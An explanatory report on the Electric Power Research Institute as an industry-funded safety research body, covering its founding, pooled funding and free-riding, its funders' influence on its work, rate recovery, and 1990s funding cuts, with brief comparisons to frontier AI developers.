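# The Electric Power Research Institute as an industry-funded safety research body

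## What EPRI is and why utilities pay for research together

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a nonprofit research body in Palo Alto, California. American electric utilities, the companies and public bodies that generate electricity or deliver it to customers, set it up in 1972 and 1973 and still supply most of its money. They use it for pooled research, in which several organisations in one industry pay for a study together and share the results. EPRI studies subjects ranging from substations to the health effects of magnetic fields, but it spends more on nuclear plants than on anything else. Much of the nuclear work concerns safety, such as how reactor metal ages and how likely a given chain of faults is to end in an accident.

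EPRI is tax-exempt in the United States as a scientific organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which also covers charities. EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 describe its mission as research and development "for the benefit of society". They also say that its members are mostly utilities, along with other businesses, government agencies and some regulators. The industry therefore pays for most of this research, whose stated purpose is to benefit the public.

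The figures for EPRI's size are its own. In an August 2026 press release, EPRI (2026) claimed that its experts "collaborate with" more than 450 companies in 45 countries, while its accounts list members in the United States and more than 38 other countries. A collaborator is presumably something looser than a member, so the 450 should not be read as a count of dues-paying utilities. In December 2025 the European Nuclear Society put EPRI's staff at over 1,300 in *EPRI Joins ENS As A New Corporate Member*, and the accounts show revenue of about $510 million for 2025. Members account for about 90 per cent of American electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's short profile, *Electric Power Research Institute*.

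EPRI's *Research Home* listed three sectors in July 2025. Generation covers fossil-fuelled and renewable power stations. Energy Delivery and Customer Solutions covers transmission lines, local networks and how customers use power. Nuclear covers operating reactors and designs for new ones. In 2025, Nuclear accounted for $184 million of EPRI's $513 million in expenses, more than twice the next largest line in the accounts.

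Klein (2026), in *Nuclear-Industrial Integration*, an EPRI slide deck from June, reported that the nuclear sector's base members account for more than 340 reactors, or more than 83 per cent of the world's commercial units. An undated EPRI page gives more than 360 reactors and nearly 85 per cent. These percentages are roughly consistent with *Nuclear power around the world*, a page from the Spanish industry association Foro Nuclear, which lists 413 reactors in operation; 340 of those would be 82 per cent, and 360 would be 87 per cent. In 2012, EPRI said its members included the operators of every nuclear plant in the United States.

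### Why one utility will not pay alone

American plants use either pressurised water reactors, which pass their heat through steam generators to a second water circuit, or boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel itself. Within each type, many plants share the same pumps, valves and alloys, so a crack found in one plant's piping may also be growing in others. EPRI's 2025 research portfolio, *Transition Nexus*, follows this division, with one programme for the steam generators of pressurised water reactors and another for the vessels and internal parts of boiling water reactors.

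Research on an equipment fault helps everyone who owns that equipment, including those who didn't pay for the research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten owners have the same pump. A study of why its seals fail would cost $10 million and be worth $3 million to each owner, and all ten would see the results.

| Owners who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
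|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.89 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | (no non-payers) |

The study is worth doing because it costs 10 and brings in 30. No owner will do it alone, because that owner would spend 10 to gain 3. If all ten owners split the bill, each comes out 2 ahead. But any owner who drops out while the other nine carry on comes out 3 ahead. Benefiting from research without helping to pay for it is called free-riding.

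On these numbers, the pool would shrink to four payers. Four still gain a little, and each knows that if one more leaves, the remaining three would lose money and drop the study. So four owners might end up subsidising six. It's also quite possible that the study never starts, since every owner would rather be among the six and can wait for somebody else to act.

The obvious way to remove the incentive to free-ride is to keep the results from anyone who hasn't paid. An outsider then gains nothing, while joining is worth 2. This works well enough for most industrial research, but it is awkward for safety research, because withholding a finding leaves a known fault in somebody's reactor, and an accident there could bring new rules and public hostility to all ten owners.

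Pooling doesn't account for benefits to people other than the owners. The benefit of 3 counts only what the owner gains. A larger study might cost 40, save the ten owners 30 between them, and be worth another 20 to the people who live near the plants. The study would be worth doing, but a pool of owners who counted only their own savings wouldn't pay for it. Some other party, usually a government, has to pay for that study or order it.

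EPRI's *Nuclear Sector Value Briefing* (2025) claims that the average full nuclear member gets $89 of "additional leverage" for every dollar it puts into base projects. That presumably refers to other members' money behind the same projects, so it reflects how widely the funding is shared and doesn't show whether the research is useful. The briefing's concrete examples are more persuasive. EPRI keeps about $20 million worth of test samples that plants rely on to comply with federal inspection requirements, and it spends about $3 million a year on risk software for members. It would make little sense for each plant to develop its own. The briefing also lists savings that individual members reported, but notes in a footnote that EPRI did not check them.

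EPRI still opens new pools as problems arise, and some recent ones include technology companies. *Powering Demand* (Renshaw, 2025), testimony to Congress on EPRI's behalf, described a project on how data centres can adjust their demand for power. Its more than 40 members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. In August 2026 EPRI announced SAFERai.power, in which utilities, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others will develop a common framework and an open-source tool for judging whether an AI system is ready for use in running the power system.

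The EPRI model now comes up in discussions of AI because a few companies train the most capable general models, and a weakness in one may well exist in the others. A company that pays to study such a weakness bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit. These companies already have a joint nonprofit for safety and security, the Frontier Model Forum, and EPRI is an older example of what such a body might become.

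### Five kinds of body around a reactor

EPRI is one of several organisations with a hand in American nuclear safety, and a newcomer can easily mistake one for another.

| Kind of body | American nuclear example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment manufacturer | Westinghouse; General Electric | Designs and sells reactors and their parts |
| Pooled research institute | EPRI | Studies technical problems that several owners share, at their expense |
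| Peer evaluator of operations | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Judges how well each owner runs its plants |
| Trade association that lobbies | Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) | Argues the industry's case to government |
| Regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Licenses and inspects plants, and enforces its rules |

Of the five, only the NRC has legal authority. A manufacturer knows its own design best, but it has sales to protect and little reason to help the owners of a competitor's reactor. INPO's evaluators look at people and procedures at a particular plant, while EPRI would study one alloy or one type of valve across all plants. NEI's role is advocacy. *Summary of June 4, 2025, Meeting Between the Nuclear Energy Institute Representatives and NRC staff* (Otto, 2025) records a routine example, a discussion of emergency preparedness that followed NEI's input on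 recent executive orders.

The regulator's side also treats them as separate. When the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed industry activities at a 2007 meeting, its agenda named NEI, EPRI and INPO individually. In practice their work overlaps somewhat. EPRI maintains a roadmap for advanced reactors with NEI, and EPRI slides show all three bodies, along with several plant owners, on the oversight committee of a project to build a search tool for the industry's documents.

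EPRI carefully separates research from bargaining. *Industry self-regulation*, an account of EPRI's role, describes it as a "cardinal principle" that EPRI does not negotiate with the NRC for any licensee or group of licensees. Instead, the licensee itself, an industry committee, or an owners group presents positions. An owners group consists of utilities that have the same type of reactor or component and fund research on its common faults.

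### Where a funder can influence research

EPRI calls itself independent, a term that needs a testable definition. A research body is independent to the extent that its funders cannot bend the research at four points: the choice of question, the conduct of the work, access to the results, and the use of the results in arguments over rules. Because a body may be more independent at some points than at others, a single verdict on EPRI would be of little use, so this report examines each later case at all four.

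EPRI has never claimed much independence from its members in choosing what to study. Loewenstein and Adamantiades (1981), writing from inside EPRI in *EPRI Nuclear Safety and Analysis Research Program*, said that the sponsoring utilities strongly influenced its priorities through advisory committees that ran parallel to its own departments. *Industry self-regulation* adds that committees of utility managers reviewed every project. There is a good case for this, since plant owners know which parts break, but they also know which answers would save them money. The 2025 briefing cites an analysis showing that certain valve actuators can generally work above their rated thrust for more than 2,000 cycles, which one American fleet used to save $24 million on deferred replacements. That may be sound engineering. The worry is that a study that might show a part wearing out early would never reach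 the agenda. Funders would then have no need to tamper with results, and outsiders would find the omission very hard to detect.

EPRI has long contracted out much of its research, and in 1981 Loewenstein and Adamantiades listed reactor vendors among the contractors, alongside engineering firms, national laboratories, universities and consultants. The NRC, EPRI and Westinghouse jointly sponsored one large series of experiments on emergency cooling. Westinghouse, which sold reactors that depended on such cooling, issued the test plans. The NRC's involvement gives some protection against this conflict of interest, but it also creates a difficulty for the NRC, which as regulator must later judge plants on evidence it helped the industry produce. An NRC paper on cooperative research (1997) includes an instruction to consider independence and public perception before entering any such programme.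 The agreement that the NRC and EPRI signed in 2021 is a compromise that allows them to do research for different purposes while sharing data and costs where both can use the data.

As in the pump example, restricting access to results gives utilities a reason to pay but makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. EPRI's practice is mixed. In 1981 members, contributing non-members, government agencies and the press could get its reports free, while the public had to pay. Today many products of its Technology Innovation programme are free to all, but its accounts show income from selling other reports. Klein's 2026 slides present "results that can be shared" beside a cost chart with the values redacted. The chart covered steam for industry, where secrecy does no obvious harm, but the same redaction in a study of cracking pipes would be more serious.

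EPRI says in T&D World's *Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI)* that it does not advocate for any specific company, sector or technology, but its results are still used in arguments over rules. Loewenstein and Adamantiades reported that safety research had on several occasions confirmed existing safety margins and identified "overly conservative controls", for instance in the treatment of decay heat, the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. Such a finding can be correct, but a utility has a much stronger motive to bring it to the NRC than to bring one that calls for stricter controls.

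EPRI staff also sit on more than 250 industry committees that, in the briefing's words, help in "shaping technology, codes, standards, and regulations". According to the briefing, one reactor developer cited an EPRI report on fuel in its construction permit application, and the NRC accepted the fuel sections without asking a technical question.

EPRI occasionally speaks in its own name, as it did when it filed formal comments on a draft climate report that the US Department of Energy released in July 2025. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of utilities, alleges that EPRI has in the past stressed costs and technical limits to argue for looser greenhouse-gas rules, and that utilities have used its research to sidestep climate science. These accusations need separate evidence, because EPRI is responsible for its own arguments but has much less control over how members use its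 published reports.

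## From the 1965 blackout to an industry institute

The proposal for an industry research body predates the great blackout of November 1965, with which EPRI's anniversary histories tend to start. Its most influential early advocate was a federal regulator, Joseph Swidler, chairman of the Federal Power Commission. In a speech in Denver on 4 June 1963 to the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned utilities, he complained that utilities spent less than 1 per cent of their revenue on research, while chemical companies spent 6 per cent and oil companies 3 per cent.

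The comparison was slightly unfair, because utilities paid for a good deal of research indirectly. Manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse developed the turbines and switchgear, then recovered the cost in their prices. According to *Managing Electrotechnology Innovation in the USA* (Lee and Loftness, 1987), this suited the utilities because they had to defend the expense of their own research to the state regulators who scrutinised their rates, whereas research included in the price of a turbine attracted fewer questions. Loftness was apparently the Robert Loftness who directed EPRI's Washington office.

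Swidler's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, was that research depended on the particular interests of individual executives, who were busy running power systems. It appears in the parts of his speech that EPRI Journal (1977) reprinted. Nobody had the job of asking what the industry as a whole needed to know. Two Californians, the consulting engineer Williams Lewis and Jesse Hobson of the Stanford Research Institute, had been making a similar case since 1954, but unlike Swidler, neither had much standing with utilities.

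He asked only for a committee to consider a permanent research organisation for the whole industry, which then consisted of about 3,500 separate entities. The committee, which included manufacturers and researchers as well as utilities, planned the Electric Research Council (ERC). From 1965 utilities could contribute voluntarily to particular ERC projects. Committees of utility engineers managed the projects part-time, and outside firms did the work.

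### The blackout and the years after it

During the evening rush hour on 9 November 1965, automatic switches disconnected a transmission line near the Ontario border. When a line disconnects, its power moves at once to the remaining lines. A line that is already heavily loaded can't take much more before its own switches open, and each loss crowds the same power onto fewer lines. Generators can then no longer match their output to demand, and they shut down to prevent damage. According to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022), the cascade cut off 30 million people in eight north-eastern states and two Canadian provinces, some for as long as 13 hours. In New York, 850,000 people were trapped in subway cars.

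A failure like this gives utilities a good reason to do research together, since it may start on another utility's line. Chauncey Starr, EPRI's first president, made a related point to Nilo Lindgren, whose article in EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) is the fullest early history of the institute. Starr said that manufacturers still supplied the parts and advised on connecting them, but that the reliability of the whole system had increasingly become a problem for the utilities' own engineers.

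The utilities nevertheless kept their joint research small. When the ERC drew up a long-term plan around 1970, they were spending $7 million to $10 million a year on its studies, and cost-conscious executives thought that was a lot.

### A tax on every kilowatt-hour

By then the old arrangement with the manufacturers was breaking down. As Lee and Loftness describe it, antitrust enforcement and cheaper foreign equipment put pressure on the manufacturers in the late 1960s, and they looked more closely at what their research earned them. Some of it earned very little, such as research on the best way to build a high-voltage line, which mattered a great deal to utilities but hardly at all to a company that sold the equipment at either end.

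In June 1971 an ERC task force published a plan, known as the green book, for $30 billion of research by the end of the century. That averages about $1 billion a year, at least a hundred times what the ERC was spending, although the total allowed for some government money. The task force also recommended a full-time organisation to manage the work.

Two months later, Senators Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Ernest Hollings made a rival proposal for a federal board to run research for the industry. They proposed it in an amendment, dated 3 August 1971, to a bill on where to build power plants. A tax of 0.15 mill (0.015 cents) on each kilowatt-hour generated would have funded the research, and a government body would have decided how to spend the money. A household that used 500 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid about 7.5 cents a month if its utility passed the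 tax on. A utility that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year would have owed $1.5 million annually.

Shearon Harris, then president of EEI, set out to organise an alternative. He told Lindgren that few chief executives saw the value of a long coordinated programme, and that most wanted to know how soon a million dollars would buy something their customers could appreciate. Harris went first to the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state regulators. In the autumn of 1971, NARUC passed a resolution that endorsed an industry programme and prepared the way for utilities to recover the cost through their rates. The utilities agreed to sponsor an institute that same autumn.

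In March 1972 Harris and Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, testified before Magnuson's committee and asked for time. Both senators doubted that the industry could handle a task this size, but they gave it a year. Harris promised that if the utilities failed, he would come back to Washington and support Magnuson's bill himself. He recalled in the 1978 EPRI Journal history that this made his argument to the chief executives very simple. If they put the institute together within a year, the industry would manage it. EPRI was incorporated that spring, in March according to Lee and Loftness and in April according to the 2022 anniversary account.

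### How much the blackout explains

Kurt Yeager, EPRI's president at its 25th anniversary, wrote in EPRI Journal (1998) that the institute "was born of crisis", and the first crisis he named was the blackout. He added that Senate proposals had "threatened" the utilities. The EPRI Journal article for the 50th anniversary also opens with the blackout, but it describes Congress's proposal for a new agency favorably, saying that Congress "acknowledged the need" for research. EPRI (1981) had been blunter in a paper about its Advisory Council, which doesn't mention the blackout and describes the institute as the product of an industry study and an alternative to a Senate plan to tax electricity for federally managed research.

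EPRI's origin can reasonably be traced to the blackout. Starr called it the "real genesis" of EPRI, and EPRI Journal argued in 1978 that the blackout provoked public and official criticism, which led to the Senate proposal, which in turn prompted the utilities to act. If that is right, the blackout and the tax threat were successive steps toward EPRI's founding, not competing explanations for it.

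The doubtful part of that account is the link between the blackout and Magnuson's amendment, which came nearly six years later. A catalogue summary of the version that came before the next Congress lists its aims as more efficient production and use of electricity, less environmental harm, and new sources of clean energy. Reliability may have come under its "other purposes", but it plainly wasn't the main selling point. Congress had passed a major environmental law in 1969, and the price of electricity had begun to rise after decades of decline. The blackout probably made senators readier to blame the utilities, though it is hard to say by how much.

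There is much stronger evidence that the Senate proposal prompted the utilities to act. They had spent little in the years since the blackout, but they agreed to sponsor an institute within a few months of the amendment. Harris, who persuaded them, said the proposed legislation had been his best argument, though he had reason to prefer a more flattering account.

Even so, the idea predated the threat. Swidler had proposed an industry body in 1963, and the green book recommended one before the August amendment. Lee and Loftness say that the bill "greatly accelerated" EPRI's creation, which seems about right. Without it, the utilities might well have set up an institute anyway, since the manufacturers were withdrawing and somebody had to do the work, but it would probably have come later and started with much less money. A comparison with AI developers would therefore depend partly on whether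 they face a similar threat.

### The 1973 hearing and Starr's terms

The proposal returned in the new Congress as S. 357. The hearing record, U.S. Congress' *Energy research and development II*, lists among the witnesses consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Georgetown University law professor William Rodgers. Harris appeared for EEI and Starr for EPRI. Starr had taken office on 1 January, and when he testified before the Senate early that year, the institute had no other employees and no headed notepaper.

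Some critics at the time dismissed the institute as a sham and said publicly that the industry couldn't get it started. The 1978 EPRI Journal history doesn't name them, so they can't safely be identified as Nader or Rodgers. Starr remembered being amused by the criticism and annoyed that a Senate committee gave it any credence. But the suspicion was reasonable, because the utilities had committed themselves only after senators proposed a tax, and an institute with one employee would have been a very inexpensive way to stop a bill.

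A federal programme would have prevented free-riding because it would have been funded by a tax. EPRI had to rely on persuasion, and in 1981 its 650 sponsors still represented only about 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity. A federal board could also have paid for studies that mainly benefited the public.

Swidler had spent years criticising the utilities, but he preferred the industry's version. He told EEI's convention in June 1972 that its great advantage was the close connection between research and the daily running of power systems. Managers would supply problems, researchers would respond with ideas and equipment, and the managers would report how these worked in practice. In his 1977 EPRI Journal interview, he said that the federal energy research agency, created since that speech, did not always have the priorities its own leaders would have chosen, because Congress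 had to authorise the spending. Some companies thought applying to it for shared funding was hardly worth the expense and delay. A federal board would therefore also have had trouble choosing questions freely, because Congress would have pressured it as the utilities might pressure an industry body.

S. 357 never became law. The same 1977 article reported that the proposal had recently been withdrawn because both government and industry had accepted EPRI, which suggests that the institute faced some version of the threat for its first four years. By early 1978 EPRI had a budget of about $220 million, more than twenty times what the ERC had spent, though the 1973 oil embargo had by then raised energy research spending generally.

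Starr took the job on his own terms. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, built the reactor company Atomics International from half a dozen people to more than 3,500, and become dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. When Harris described the planned institute to him over lunch in 1972 and asked for names, Starr said he might be interested himself. At a later dinner, he questioned Harris about how far the utilities would go. He also thought the plan focused too much on hardware.

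According to a 2022 account in EPRI Journal, Starr set one condition, that EPRI's research be independent and serve society at large. His three-page letter to the selection committee was more calculating. In it he called for complete objectivity and urged EPRI to involve people concerned with environmental and social effects. But he added that this would make "opinion leaders" a party to solving national problems, win the institute broad intellectual support and turn it into a symbol of the industry's social responsibility. If the research made the utilities look irresponsible, EPRI would have to choose between objectivity and the industry's image.

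The utilities gave him a five-year contract with "no strings", and he used that freedom to announce EPRI's programme at a press conference in February 1973, before his first meeting with its Board. He also argued successfully against backing the Clinch River breeder reactor, a demonstration plant that he feared would drain the institute's money. EPRI decided early on not to appear for either side in adversarial proceedings, because it would soon look like the utilities' advocate if they could call it as a witness. By 1978 it was reconsidering whether it could offer expert testimony to regulators without taking sides.

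Starr said in the 1978 EPRI Journal history that the Board, made up of utility chief executives, had never asked him to compromise a finding or withhold a technical result. This is useful testimony about how the research was conducted and shared, but it comes from the institute's president in its own magazine. Starr was also unusually confident and had a personal guarantee, so his successors might have found it harder to refuse the Board.

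### Who did the work and who reviewed it

EPRI was to plan and manage research and leave most of the experiments to others. Harris had already assured the senators that manufacturers would keep their traditional role. He worried that an institute funded by utilities might compete unfairly with them and give them less reason to invest. According to EPRI's 1981 paper, contracting out also let the institute draw on expertise and laboratories anywhere in the country and change direction without finding new work for its own scientists. The paper adds that this arrangement also gave results to companies that might want to sell the product.

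Lee and Loftness say that the work was to go, as far as possible, to vendors who would later supply the hardware. For safety research, this created the same conflict of interest as in the Westinghouse cooling experiments.

Swidler disliked total dependence on contractors. He wanted EPRI to do some research in its own laboratories, similar to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In his EPRI Journal interview he cited the limits of directing work at a distance and the possibility of conflicts. He also thought that EPRI's staff would judge other people's research better if they did some themselves. In 1977 he still expected EPRI to start doing its own research. EPRI later set up several specialised test centres, but contractors operated them.

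EPRI inherited its utility committees from the ERC, where they had managed projects directly. Starr moved their members into advisory roles and gave the management to full-time staff, a change that he said "came with a lot of pain". The committees remained large, and in 1981 about 450 industry representatives periodically reviewed the programme's details and priorities. It isn't entirely clear how far their role had shrunk, because Starr describes it as advisory, while Lee and Loftness say the task forces and committees planned the programme.

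EPRI's research soon shifted towards the utilities' immediate problems. Harris had justified EPRI to the Senate partly by the need for long-range, high-risk work that manufacturers wouldn't do. Yet in 1974, according to a chronology in EPRI Journal, half of its research money went to near-term objectives and only 10 per cent to long-term ones. Starr had expected to run a small number of large projects with about 300 staff. Instead he had nearly 420 by early 1978, because utilities kept bringing in problems that he had assumed they could handle. For example, the equipment they had bought for $400 million to remove sulphur from chimney gases worked badly.

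This drift may have helped nuclear safety. Owners of an early type of boiling water reactor, the Mark I, were among those who asked EPRI for help. EPRI agreed to study the questions they had in common but left the owners, manufacturers and engineers to fix specific designs. Pooled research is relatively easy to start when a fault already worries plant owners, but no owner will ask about a fault that nobody has noticed yet. One would hope to find such faults through long-term research.

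EPRI's stated policy in 1977 was to put the information it developed into the public domain, but it made exceptions. That year it agreed with eight European utilities to exchange data on nuclear fuel and reactor cores. EPRI Journal reported that the parties would keep the detailed data confidential for five years to protect possible patents. Some of the exchange covered how fuel performs in working reactors, which would have interested outside safety researchers.

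### The Advisory Council

EPRI's founders recognised that committees of utility engineers might not know what the general public wanted, so they created an Advisory Council of 25 outsiders. Seven were state utility commissioners chosen by NARUC. The others came from various parts of society and, according to EPRI's 1981 paper, were to have relevant knowledge and a "sincere interest in helping the industry serve the public". That wording leaves room for critics, but it would hardly encourage anyone to appoint a determined opponent of nuclear power.

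The commissioners got their seats through a bargain. Swidler, a member of the organising group, recalled that EPRI could not start without the regulators' approval. The regulators didn't want to help manage it, because that might restrict their freedom to object later, so they asked for seven places on a council instead. The choice was sensible because they would have to decide whether customers should pay for EPRI. It also meant that the outsiders with the most leverage over the institute had declined any power to direct it.

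The Board appointed the Council, and EPRI staff supported its work. The Council could review the programme for balance and relevance to the public interest, warn EPRI about political and social trends, and carry out studies if the Board or the president asked for them. It could not order or stop a project, or publish a result that EPRI wanted to withhold. EPRI did not expect the Council to reach agreed positions, and without them its advice would have been easier to set aside.

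In practice the Council had less influence than this description suggests. Swidler, by then a member, said in his 1977 EPRI Journal interview that it had "pretty well been limited to advising the staff", which he found unsatisfactory. The Council had recently formed four committees and was trying to arrange regular contact with the Board. Swidler insisted that it wanted no more than an advisory role.

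The reserved seats also left a gap in representation. The seven commissioners represented ratepayers, who want reliable power at a low price. Reactor safety was a federal responsibility outside the commissioners' normal work. They had good reason to ask whether a study was worth its cost to customers, but it was much less clear who on the Council would ask for a study that might show a plant needed an expensive repair.

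## How members pay, and what happened when competition came

When a utility applies to change its rates, state utility commissioners still decide whether its customers pay for EPRI. Kentucky's Case 2025-00208 shows how the cost of an EPRI programme reaches a household's bill.

East Kentucky Power Cooperative generates power for sixteen local cooperatives, which supply more than 570,000 homes, farms and businesses. After it applied in August 2025, the staff of the state's Public Service Commission asked what it spent on research, how the research bodies set their fees and what it expected to gain. Its *Responses to Staff's First Information Request* (2025) shows that it paid EPRI more than it paid any other research body: $552,681 in 2020, $554,006 in 2021, $516,657 in 2022 and $535,112 in 2023.

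### From the price list to the bill

EPRI offers its members a list of programmes with a price for each. The cooperative pays for the programmes its departments choose, plus any supplemental projects, which cover extra work on a specific problem. Its application was based on 2023, but it tried and failed to get that year's price list, so it filed the 2025 list instead. The Commission's staff therefore knew how much the cooperative had paid EPRI in 2023, but not the individual prices that made up the total.

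The cooperative also pays for research through the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), a trade association whose research department sets dues by a formula. Members that sell more power pay more, regardless of what they want the department to study. In 2023 the cooperative paid $151,303, including the share it pays on behalf of its sixteen owners. That was 3.78 per cent of the department's revenue, while its much larger payment to EPRI was 0.115 per cent of EPRI's revenue.

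The two payment systems encourage different research. Dues set by a formula can fund a study that no single department would have chosen. A price list lets a company that burns coal and gas avoid paying for reactor research, which presumably helps keep it as a member.

A price list also means that members mostly influence individual programmes. The cooperative filed EPRI's descriptions of the programmes it had chosen. One of them, *Program 1*, on power quality (disturbances in the supply that can damage or upset equipment), had estimated funding of $2.5 million for 2025. A programme on corporate sustainability had $2 million. A hypothetical member putting $50,000 into the power-quality programme would provide 2 per cent of that programme's money, but only about 0.01 per cent of EPRI's. A few withdrawals could therefore end a line of work even while the institute was financially secure.

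East Kentucky Power Cooperative explained these choices in its *EPRI Program Advisor Value Statements* (2025). It wrote that the sustainability programme's research could benefit daily operations and long-range planning, and inform its own sustainability work. It gave no estimate of savings, so the Commission would have had trouble judging whether the programme was worth its price.

In Kentucky, a utility has to prove that its proposed rates are fair, just and reasonable. The Kentucky Public Service Commission starts from the utility's costs in a past year, adjusts them for anything unusual or improper, and sets rates that should recover the total. In its *Order* (2026), the Commission allowed an increase of about $63.7 million, bringing the total to about $1.13 billion a year. EPRI's fees are less than 0.05 per cent of that, or about 94 cents a year from each home, farm and business if all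 paid an equal share.

The commissioners were much stricter about some other dues. They removed $659,637 that the cooperative had paid to five organisations, including NRECA and the Edison Electric Institute, even though a settlement had left these dues in. The state's attorney general and a steel company had objected to the dues, saying the organisations engaged in advocacy, but then agreed to the settlement. The cooperative had argued that only 10 per cent of its NRECA dues went to activities that customers shouldn't pay for, but the commissioners said it didn't have enough evidence for this estimate.

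EPRI wasn't among the five, so its $535,112 apparently stayed in rates. This gives EPRI a financial as well as a reputational reason to stay away from lobbying. There is some risk that its dues could be excluded from rates, because the Kentucky Public Service Commission included "regulatory policy research" among the activities that can disqualify an organisation's dues. Some of EPRI's work, such as its formal comments on the federal climate report, comes fairly close to that description. If several states took a strict view of such work, members would have to pay for it themselves or ask EPRI to stop.

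Cost recovery also removes the financial incentive to free-ride. In the pump example, an owner who dropped out of the full pool saved its $1 million share. If customers repay that share through their rates, the owner gains nothing by leaving.

In practice, some of the incentive remains. Rates stay fixed between rate cases, and the Kentucky cooperative agreed to wait at least three years before seeking another general increase. If it left EPRI during that time, its rates would still include the money for EPRI's fees. Its customers own it, so they might eventually benefit, but an investor-owned utility in that position could keep the saving for its shareholders.

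### What the income figures measure

Figures for EPRI's size over the years are easy to misread because they measure different things. EPRI Journal's *Celebrating the Past, Powering the Future* (1998) gives an annual budget of about $500 million and roughly 700 members. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony to Congress from its auditing agency, the GAO, counts only members' contributions. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Utility-backed climate framework could weaken emissions targets* puts utilities' membership dues for 2024 at more than $238 million, which it describes as about half of EPRI's funding.

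| Year | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About $220 million | Annual budget | EPRI Journal |
| 1994 | $424 million | Members' contributions, in 1995 dollars | GAO |
| 1996 | $300 million | Members' contributions, in 1995 dollars | GAO |
| 1998 | About $500 million | Annual budget | EPRI Journal |
| 2023 | About $464 million | Revenue | East Kentucky Power Cooperative |
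| 2024 | Over $238 million | Membership dues from utilities | Energy and Policy Institute |
| 2025 | About $510 million | Revenue | EPRI's accounts |

The claim that dues supply about half of EPRI's income is consistent with the other figures. Dues of $238 million would be 51 per cent of 2023 revenue and 47 per cent of 2025 revenue. Utilities' total share is probably larger, because members also pay for supplemental projects, which the dues figure may not include.

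The Energy and Policy Institute also reports that utility executives hold the vast majority of seats on EPRI's board. This is a critic's account, but the original board had a similar make-up. So even if dues are only half of EPRI's income, utilities still control its board.

EPRI has also shrunk since the 1990s. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so a budget of $500 million then would be worth nearly $1 billion now. If budget and revenue are roughly comparable, EPRI is about half the size it was. Dues seem to have fallen further, since the 2024 figure is well below the 1996 contributions even before adjusting for inflation. The older figures may have included payments that EPRI now classes separately, which would explain part of that drop.

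### The test of the 1990s

For EPRI's first two decades, most of its members were monopolies. Each served its own territory at prices set by a state commission, which generally let it recover research costs from customers. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 encouraged competition in wholesale power. In April 1996 federal regulators required utilities to open their transmission lines to other sellers, and by early 1998 at least 17 states, with more than half of the country's retail customers, had adopted plans to restructure the industry.

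Utilities cut their research before most of this competition arrived. Their spending on electricity research fell by about 33 per cent between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million (in 1995 dollars). Research managers told GAO that their companies were preparing for competition by cutting costs wherever they could. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 38 expected to cut research further and only 2 expected to increase it.

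The savings were so small that they could hardly decide whether a utility kept its customers. The managers said utilities had spent, on average, about 0.3 per cent of their 1994 revenue on research, so cutting it by a third would save about 0.1 per cent of revenue. Research was probably an attractive target because the saving shows up in the next budget, while the harm comes late and is hard to trace.

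Members' contributions to EPRI also fell, by nearly 30 per cent in two years, from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Of the 80 companies, 12 left EPRI, but most stayed and paid less. Unlike the owners in the pump example, who pay either a full share or nothing, EPRI's members could reduce their payments gradually and keep some of the benefits.

This is fairly good evidence that cost recovery had kept utilities in the pool. The technical case for sharing research hadn't changed much between 1994 and 1996, because utilities still owned similar equipment with similar faults. But a utility could no longer count on recovering its dues from customers, and a rival that paid no dues might be able to charge less.

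The explanation isn't conclusive, because it rests mostly on what research managers told the auditors, who didn't compare utilities in restructuring states with utilities elsewhere. Earlier spending may also have been too high. Under the old system, utilities could earn a fixed return on research that a commission allowed into the rate base, the investment on which it calculates their profit. That might have encouraged them to fund projects of little value. GAO concluded that the economic consequences of the cuts were unclear.

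The cuts fell most heavily on work with distant or widely shared benefits. Managers moved money from joint projects to proprietary ones that might quickly benefit their own company. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in about 1998, reports that the electric and gas industry cut basic research by two-thirds between 1995 and 1996 while spending more on development projects. GAO found that advanced technology projects were often delayed, scaled back or cancelled, though cuts in federal funding also contributed.

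EPRI had less basic research to lose. The same essay calls it one of the most successful collaborative research institutions, but says it had always favoured applied work, partly because practical engineers dominated it and partly because it was under pressure for quick results. The essay contrasts it with Bell Labs, whose costs AT&T, as a monopoly, could hide in telephone bills. That protection gave Bell's researchers time for work such as the transistor.

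EPRI tried to hold on to its members by giving them more choice. Kurt Yeager, its president, announced in EPRI Journal in 1998 that EPRI had adopted "a new business model", more responsive to members and better suited to competition. It was also seeking support from newer companies in the energy business. He didn't describe the model in detail, so it's hard to say how much had changed by then. By 2025, at least, the Kentucky cooperative's departments were choosing from a priced list.

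Letting members choose which programmes to fund probably kept some companies in EPRI that would otherwise have left, but it also split the common pool into many smaller ones, each of which needs enough buyers. Long-term research suffers most, because a department head who picks programmes to meet this year's needs has little reason to pay for a study that might help a successor in fifteen years. Department heads also have little reason to pay for research on a hazard that arises from the interaction of several systems, since it belongs to no particular department.

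It is unclear whether EPRI's nuclear research lost less funding than its other research in the 1990s, because GAO reported EPRI's losses as a single total. GAO did break down the federal energy department's budget, in which nuclear research fell by about 51 per cent between 1993 and the request for 1999, but Congress had its own reasons for that cut. One might expect reactor owners to have been more loyal to EPRI than other members were, since an accident at one plant would affect them all. Nuclear is now EPRI's largest area of spending, which fits that expectation, but much else has happened since the 1990s.

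### Proposals to make everyone pay

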